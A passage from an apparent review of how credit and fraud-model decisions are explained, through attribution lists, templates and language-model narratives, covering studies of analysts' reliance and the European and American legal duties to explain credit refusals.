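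Early versions displayed SHAP plots next to the model's score. The analysts found these slow to interpret and had to know how each feature was defined. They said the texts let them judge more quickly whether an alert was plausible before starting an investigation. They also valued being told about warning signs other than transactions, which they might not normally monitor.

Part of this benefit probably came from better labels. The language model could describe a feature called "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" as a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. A table with readable feature names would have helped too, and a programmer would only need to write the names once. The texts are closer to an annotated list than to a narrative in Cedro and Martens' sense, since each red flag is listed separately with a reference to its evidence. That format lets an analyst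 check a claim quickly, which suits readers with strict standards.

Before the launch, independent evaluators who didn't know which model had written which text scored three language models on 20 alerts, from 1 to 5:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausible link to known mule behaviour | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
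| Usable in the analyst's report | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and the fastest but left out more of the relevant signals than Qwen. All three models sometimes exaggerated SHAP scores, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. The bank responded with stricter prompts and periodic human review. A program that compared every number with the list would catch the exaggerated scores before an analyst saw them.

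All 20 test alerts were about confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show how the texts read when the customer is innocent. This matters because the prompt has a place for red flags but none for evidence in the customer's favour. A credit explanation with the same structure would leave out the good repayment record of an applicant the model had wrongly rated as risky.

In the system's first month with three full-time analysts, 89% of reviewed alerts turned out to be mules, against 61% for the previous system. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled. But the previous system was a set of fixed rules, and the new one changed both the detection model and the explanations, so the improvement could have come entirely from the model.

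The yield is also a poor measure of the texts because the analysts who read them decided which alerts to confirm. If a persuasive text led an analyst to confirm a doubtful case, the yield would go up. To separate the effects, the bank would need to show the same alerts to some analysts with the text and to others without it, and check their decisions against outcomes that the analysts hadn't influenced.

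### A controlled test with professional analysts

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this kind with attribution lists. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real card payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model scores payments from 0 to 1,000, and the system approves those under 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the rest, much as a loan officer reviews applicants between two cut-offs. In the test, the analysts could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

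The researchers measured accuracy and also the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue from perfect decisions. With the costs they assumed, and $v_i$ as the value of payment $i$, the formula is:

$$\text{Revenue lost}=\frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, declined}}0.8\,v_i+\sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}3\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}}4\,v_i}$$

The figure of 4 includes the customer's expected future purchases. Declining an honest customer costs 0.8 times the payment, because some customers will pay another way and most will come back. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its amount. Lenders face a similar imbalance, since a default usually costs far more than a good loan earns.

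The analysts saw 500 payments in each condition. The decision times include an assumed ten minutes for each payment passed to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time | Sure of their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 12% |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 24% |
| Data, score and SHAP list | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 27% |
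| Data, score and LIME list | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 36% |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s | Similar to score alone |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but revenue hardly changed because they mainly avoided declining honest customers, which is the less costly mistake. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue. The SHAP list slowed the analysts down significantly, and the LIME list made them significantly more confident.

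The analysts rated the information they had much lower when the list contained random or irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Yet their decisions were about as good with these lists as with the real ones. The strict standards that Zandi and colleagues found among professionals therefore do not guarantee better decisions.

With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't assign different people to different conditions, so everyone went through the conditions in the same order. The SHAP list was the first explanation, and the random and irrelevant lists came last. The analysts may have learned to ignore explanations, which would make the later ones look less harmful.

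The same analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which covered 1,300 payments and was more favourable to explanations. Seeing the model score alone made the analysts less accurate, and adding explanations recovered much of the loss. However, half of the payments were fraudulent, compared with a real rate of 15%, and the experiment measured accuracy without considering each payment's value. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix put the analysts at a disadvantage because they would have expected much less fraud. Tests of credit explanations that use equal numbers of good and bad borrowers could have the same problem.

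In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the lists had drawn their attention to parts of the data, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their own past decisions. A narrative could include this context if the program supplied it, but a language model given only the scores would have to make it up, as phi-2 did.

### Following the model when it is wrong

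The best evidence comes from lay people because there is no comparable controlled test of professionals reading credit narratives. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, participants first judged each of the ten loan applications alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their minds. The model was right for 70% of the applications. The table shows each group's results, including what participants did when they disagreed with the model.

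| Explanation | Final accuracy | Agreed with the model | Gave up a wrong judgement when the model was right | Kept a right judgement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot with buttons that raised the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

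The differences in accuracy are not significant, and every group did worse than someone who followed the model every time. Explanations made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Every type of explanation cut by about half or more the share of people who kept a correct judgement when the model's advice was wrong. That share was lowest with the GPT-4 chatbot, significantly lower than with the dashboard. The model was wrong about three of the ten applications, so this measure is based on at most three cases per person.

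Over-reliance of this kind would be especially harmful in a loan officer's work, because lenders send borderline cases to a person precisely when the model is least certain. If an explanation leads the officer to agree with the model whether or not it is right, the lender pays for a review that doesn't affect the decision.

Marusich and colleagues tested whether the tone of a narrative matters by asking 320 people, recruited online, to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the person's data and a prediction by GPT-4o. Three-quarters also saw GPT-4o's explanation, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was explaining its own prediction, not another model's scores.

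People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Further analysis suggests this is because the explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones. Extremely persuasive texts didn't increase agreement significantly, and they slowed people down, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. About 30% of participants beat GPT-4o's accuracy with the prediction alone and 31% with the neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles, though these differences could be due to chance.

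A plain narrative can therefore increase reliance even when it isn't written to persuade. The effect on loan officers could be larger, because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

*From Text to Trust* (2025), by contrast, tested a language model's analyses on participants predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. The analyses did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their reliance on the model's advice, whether shown all at once or in steps. None of these experiments found that text made people significantly more accurate.

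### Sensible explanations of bad data

The participants in those studies had correct data, but Lukassen and colleagues also tested what happens when the data are wrong. Their study of electricity forecasts had five experiments and 2,730 judgements, and used the same two language models to write the narratives and to stand in for human readers. All the readers had the data and the SHAP scores, and usually the forecasting model's accuracy figures.

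| Task | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Say how the forecast would move if three features changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after seeing five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a sound forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
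| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the gains in the table is statistically significant, but the experiments used only 60 weeks of data, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. For the task with five examples, the results are consistent with odds of a correct answer anywhere from slightly lower to more than four times higher.

Narratives had a small effect on confidence. In the placebo experiment, average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right narrative and to 3.90 with a narrative about a different week. The second increase was just short of statistically significant. In the two experiments on changed features and examples, narratives hardly affected confidence.

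The clearest result is for corrupted data. Lukassen and colleagues altered past electricity use so that winter weeks looked unusually low and summer weeks unusually high. They ran the forecasting model and SHAP on the altered data, then had the language models write narratives. The narratives described the scores as if they were normal, and readers who saw them missed the problem 85% of the time, compared with 70% without narratives.

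Readers also objected less often to sound forecasts, wrongly calling 5.0% of them unreliable without a narrative and 1.7% with one. The researchers estimated that narratives cut the odds of an objection by about two-thirds for both sound and unreliable forecasts, although the result for sound forecasts was not quite statistically significant. The narratives seem to have made readers less suspicious in general, without affecting their ability to tell sound forecasts from unreliable ones.

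This could easily happen in credit. Suppose a clerk adds a zero to an applicant's debt. The credit-scoring model estimates a high risk, SHAP gives the debt a large score, and a language model writes that heavy borrowing suggests the applicant is overstretched. The narrative would pass every check against the scores, because the error was in the data before SHAP calculated them. The $92,000 loan in Pratama and Tseng's audit was similar, because phi-2 treated an application far outside the training data as an ordinary one.

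A program can compare an application with the range of the training data and warn the officer when a value falls outside it. Lukassen and colleagues recommend keeping this warning separate from the narrative, and preferably showing it first, so that fluent text doesn't obscure it. No one has tested whether human readers respond to narratives about bad data as these language models did.

### Making officers question the model

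How the lender asks its staff to use the model may matter more than the format of the explanation. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Software that prompts people to reflect doesn't always have this effect. One of the chatbots in the loan experiment compared the participant's own three reasons with the model's, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

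Loan officers also have to want the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, this avoidance almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, so they were not avoiding explanations in general.

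In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when they would have improved decisions by complementing what the participants already knew. For instance, an officer may know that an applicant has just started a permanent job. If the explanation shows that a gap in employment caused the high risk estimate, the officer can use that knowledge to judge whether the estimate is out of date.

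The avoidance also faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial. More officers may therefore read a narrative written in financial terms, but it could hide the information that would make them step in. GPT-4.1's narrative about the young German applicant, for example, played down the effect of her sex, so an officer who read only that text would have had no reason to question the model on her behalf.

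## What the law requires an applicant to be told

Lenders can choose what to show a loan officer, but the law requires them to tell a refused applicant certain things. European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of an automated credit decision in a form they can understand. American law requires lenders to state the main reasons for a refusal accurately but not to explain them, so a reply can meet the requirements of one system and not the other.

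### A refused phone contract

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It arose after a mobile operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

After CK complained, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) guarantees to people who face automated decisions. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient because it did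 not let CK work out how the agency had reached her score. The agency disclosed nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

The Vienna court that heard the new case saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. That information showed CK as having very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

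The Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data used as factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. Disclosing all these items would come close to publishing a scorecard. If the model added up fixed points, CK could use them to recalculate her own score. The formula for a model made of hundreds of trees would run to many pages, and no factor would have a fixed value.

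### What the Court of Justice held

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025. It held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court based this standard on the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, neither of which they can do without understanding the reasons.

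Under the ruling, a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used.

The Court also said, as an example, that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court left that finding to the national court, so this kind of explanation is not compulsory and may not be enough in other cases.

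In the earlier worked example of high debt and a short credit history, with a cut-off of 25%, such an explanation could read: "We estimated your risk at 55%, and our limit is 25%. Without the high debt, the estimate would have been 15%, and we would have approved the loan. With a longer credit history but the same debt, it would have been 30%, and we would still have refused." A program can fill in these sentences, but it must first run the credit-scoring model on the changed data, because a feature's attribution score does not measure how much changing that feature would lower the estimated risk.

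The phrase "how far" also matters. In the study by Cheon and colleagues, one applicant would have been approved at 66% credit use but not at 55%, so telling the applicant that lower credit use would have helped would be misleading.

The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria's law was incompatible with this because, as a rule, it denied access wherever access would compromise a trade secret. A lender therefore can't refuse to give any explanation on the ground that its model is confidential.

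The Court treated the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation. People can obtain the personal data a company holds on them, and so find out whether a recorded income is wrong, even if the explanation gives no figures. CK could also demand the credit profile the operator had actually used, and an explanation of why it differed from the profile she had received.

### The three formats under the European ruling

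An attribution list does better than a formula because it shows which data the model used and the applicant's values. But Xuan and colleagues found in tests that lay readers often misread such lists, and a column of signed decimals is barely intelligible if the plus sign isn't defined. A list cut to the top four or five features can also leave out data the model used. If the applicant's date of birth falls below the cutoff, for example, the applicant can't tell that the lender used it. The lender could fix this by naming all the data used in one sentence, then explaining only the features that mattered most.

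A templated description can meet the standard if its developer defines the directions in ordinary words, includes the values and adds a sentence on what would have changed the result. Fixed wording can fail, as Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting did. The remark was short and easy to read, but it described a general method and gave CK no information about her own result.

A narrative is the easiest format to read, but it must describe the principles that the company actually applied. It fails this requirement if it reverses the sign of a feature's contribution or invents an account of the model weighing one feature after another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's untested advice to ask for a shorter loan would also fail if a lender presented it as what would change the result.

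Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities recommend telling people which categories of data go into a decision and why the company considers them relevant. So far, only narratives have given reasons why a feature matters. Standard reasons written by the lender's own staff would meet the recommendation better than reasons that a language model makes up for each letter.

### How legal experts judged credit explanations

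In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts in AI and law to judge explanations of a bank's automated decision on a credit application against the GDPR. The experts saw several types of explanation, including SHAP scores and contrastive explanations, which show similar applicants who got the opposite result. Nine experts completed a valid questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six.

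The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts' judgments of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision. The Court of Justice used the same test in CK's case.

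Nine hand-picked experts can't settle what the law requires, and a court may be more lenient or stricter. Their complaint about intelligibility still deserves attention, because they read legal texts for a living and can probably follow an unfamiliar explanation better than most loan applicants. The study also distinguished the interests of lenders, who have reasons to disclose little, from those of applicants, who need enough information to object. State and colleagues list contestability, transparency thresholds and intellectual property among the questions that lawyers still need to resolve.

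The researchers tested explanations of the system's output, not narratives written by a language model. A fluent narrative would probably have resolved some of the complaints that the explanations were hard to understand, but if it were written from the same SHAP scores, it would lack the same information they did.

### Newer European rules

The GDPR right that CK used applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that an agency's score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. A lender whose officers actually decide the borderline cases may still fall outside the rule.

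The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, gives consumers rights whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. They can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. National law implementing the directive is due to apply from 20 November 2026.

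Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers credit because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Under the Act as adopted, the right applies from 2 August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems.

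An attribution list, a template filled from it and a narrative written from it all explain the model's estimate, but not the system's role in the decision. They don't include the cut-off, or whether an officer looked at the case and could have decided differently. A lender would have to add this information from its own procedures.

### The American notice

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice and either give the reasons or explain how to get them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant.

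Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. An explanation that gave the German applicant only the estimated risk of 70% and the limit of 25% would therefore fail. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds these points:

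- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The commentary lets lenders give "length of residence" as a reason, rather than "too short a period of residence". It also requires them to name a factor such as the age of a car even if applicants can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, so an accurate notice may not be informative.

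The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample notices. One is a checklist of 23 reasons, from "length of employment" to "bankruptcy", with a space for others. Another is a letter for lenders that use credit scoring. It explains in standard wording that the system assigns points to each item of information, then says "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were" and lists reasons in bullet points, such as "type of occupation" and "insufficient credit experience".

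This letter is in effect a templated description, and its sentences are even less detailed than those in the Antwerp benchmark. It gives no values, ranks or sizes, and no direction for "type of occupation". Unlike most narratives, it mentions that the reasons depend on a comparison with other applicants.

An American applicant may also receive a second list. If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau, another law requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent inquiries are one of them. These factors explain the bureau's score, and under the commentary they do not replace the lender's own reasons. A narrative that merged the two lists could easily present the bureau's reasons as the lender's.

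### From points to reasons

The commentary describes two ways of choosing reasons from a credit-scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. If $s_i$ is the applicant's points for factor $i$ and $\bar s_i$ is the average in the comparison group, the shortfall is

$$d_i=\bar s_i-s_i$$

The comparison group can be applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. The choice can change the reasons, as in this invented scorecard with a pass mark of 120:

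| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 62 | 22 |
| Share of credit in use | 15 | 35 | 20 | 33 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 24 | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| Recent applications | 10 | 17 | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| **Total** | **85** | **121** | **36** | **150** | **65** |

A lender that gives two reasons would report credit use and recent applications if it compares the applicant with the first group, and payment history and credit use if it compares them with the second. Both answers comply with the law, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time, because it compares them with people who were only just approved.

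For a scorecard, the shortfall is the SHAP score with its sign reversed. The points add up without joint effects, so revealing a feature changes the total by $s_i-\bar s_i$, whatever the order. SHAP therefore reproduces the first method when the reference group is the applicants who just passed, and the second when it is all applicants. Albini and colleagues argue that lenders should choose the reference group with the applicant's aims in mind, and this applies directly to these notices.

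The commentary to Regulation B describes two methods for choosing the reasons to give an applicant, both based on how far the applicant's points for each feature fall below an average. A lender can't calculate these shortfalls for boosted trees, which don't assign fixed points to features. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. A lender can easily show this similarity for a scorecard, but a complex model has no shortfalls to compare the SHAP scores with, so the lender can only test those scores against the model's behaviour.

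Next, a program has to turn the chosen features into phrases, which lenders often store as numbered reason codes. It should drop features that lowered the risk, combine columns that describe the same thing, and then look up a phrase for each remaining feature. The last step can introduce errors even if the scores are correct. According to the appendix, ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough. A lender that considers only bank references must cite "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

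The sample checklist fits modern models poorly. Of the five usual kinds of credit-bureau feature that FinRegLab lists, two have no obvious match: the share of available credit in use and the mix of account types. The similar phrase "Excessive obligations in relation to income" doesn't describe high credit use, because someone with a large income can use 99% of a small credit limit. To cite either feature, the lender would have to write its own phrase, which the appendix allows.

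If an application's score falls into a grey band and a loan officer then refuses it, the commentary requires the notice to give reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment. If the application passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment alone. A system that writes every letter from the SHAP table would give false reasons in the second case, even if the text matched the table exactly.

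### The withdrawn guidance

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The first, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03), took the position that lenders may not use a model so opaque that they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. A footnote addressed SHAP and similar methods without naming them. It stated that because post hoc explanations only approximate a model, lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

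The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), first came out in September 2023 and dealt with the sample checklist. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the CFPB accepted checklist reasons only if they were the specific and principal reasons for the decision. Lenders could not use broad or vague reasons that obscured the real ones.

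The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a Federal Register (2025) notice covering 67 documents. It explained in general terms that it now issues guidance only where this is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, and that it is cutting back enforcement. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the agency will not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The withdrawal notice makes no specific criticism of either circular on credit refusals, though it does criticise an opinion on fees for account information. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), therefore slightly overstates the point when it says that the notice does not question the content of any of the withdrawn guidance.

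Most of what the circulars required is also in the rules themselves. Regulation B still requires creditors to give specific and principal reasons, the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate, and the appendix still forbids ticking the closest box on the sample form. CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix C to Part 1002*, checked on 24 August 2026, still includes the sample forms and that warning.

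Lenders no longer have an explicit statement about validating post hoc explanations, but they are still responsible for the accuracy of the reasons they give. A lender that sends reasons generated with SHAP without validating them therefore still takes a legal risk. The CFPB is less likely to act on it, but other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

### Which faults break which duty

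The table applies the American and European rules to faults found in the three formats. These are interpretations, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| Fault | Format where it arises | American notice | European explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined plus and minus signs | List | Fails if the reader can't tell which features were reasons for the refusal | Not intelligible |
| A feature that helped the applicant appears as a reason | Narrative, or a template with no filter on direction | Inaccurate reason | Misdescribes what the lender applied |
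| The main reason is missing | Narrative | Omits a principal reason | Probably insufficient |
| A stock phrase only roughly fits the feature | Template | Inaccurate reason | Misleading about the data used |
| An invented reason, such as "unstable income" | Narrative | Inaccurate if it reads as a factor in the decision | Misdescribes what the lender applied |
| No values | Template | Allowed | Applicant can request the data separately |
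| No account of what would change the result | All three | Allowed | May fall short |

Phi-2's narrative about the $92,000 loan would break US rules at least twice, because it gives income as a reason even though income lowered the risk, and it leaves out the loan amount. The applicant whose old default was masked by the loan grade could receive a notice that cites only the grade. That would come close to citing the lender's own score, which Regulation B doesn't accept as a reason.

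The rules also give some idea of which errors matter most. An error in direction can turn a true statement into a false reason. The commentary doesn't require reasons to be in order, so an error in rank does no legal harm unless it pushes a principal reason off the list. Most of the errors in the drafts tested in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* were errors in rank, and many of those would not have mattered in an American notice. GPT-4.1 also gave the wrong direction for about 22 of 300 features, and those errors would have mattered.

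### Sex and age as reasons

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. An American lender therefore couldn't lawfully use the random forest from the Antwerp benchmark, however it worded the explanation, because the model gave the 22-year-old German applicant a score of −0.03 for being female.

If a lender used the model anyway and refused someone like her, the format of the explanation would determine whether she learned that her sex was a factor, because the four-feature template leaves it out.

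A notice that omits an illegally used factor might still comply with the rule on notices, since a factor that ranks fifth may not be a principal reason. The CFPB, quoting court decisions in its 2022 circular, said that one purpose of the notice is to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. A list that stops at four reasons weakens that effect. In Europe, the same omission would be a fault in the explanation, because the person must be able to understand which personal data the lender used.

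The opposite error is to give as a reason a feature that the model didn't use, as GPT-4o-mini did with some students' health. A credit letter that wrongly gave the applicant's sex as a reason would breach the duty to give accurate reasons.

In the United States, a statistically sound credit-scoring system can count youth against an applicant, so "age" can be a lawful reason in a notice to a 22-year-old. But the system may not assign a negative value to the age of anyone aged 62 or over, who must be treated at least as favourably as younger applicants. A SHAP score is a poor test of compliance because its sign can depend on the reference group. A lender could check more directly by rerunning an older applicant's data with younger ages and seeing whether the estimated risk ever falls.

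The law limits a loan officer's use of age more strictly than a model's. In their part of a decision, officers may use age only to interpret other facts, such as the short employment record of someone who has just entered the job market. In the XAIstories narrative, the applicant's youth could have raised concerns about a thin credit history. An officer who read that about a borderline applicant and refused her a loan because of her age would break the rule, even if the model had lawfully used her age in its score.

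American lenders now face less legal risk from using features that merely correlate with age or sex. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Rule Summaries* from NASCUS, an association of state credit-union regulators. Regulation B now states that the Act doesn't prohibit neutral criteria because of their effects. They violate it only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people on that basis. A lender could usually reject an applicant for having spent a short time in a job, even if that partly reflects the applicant's youth, but the notice must still give length of employment as the reason.
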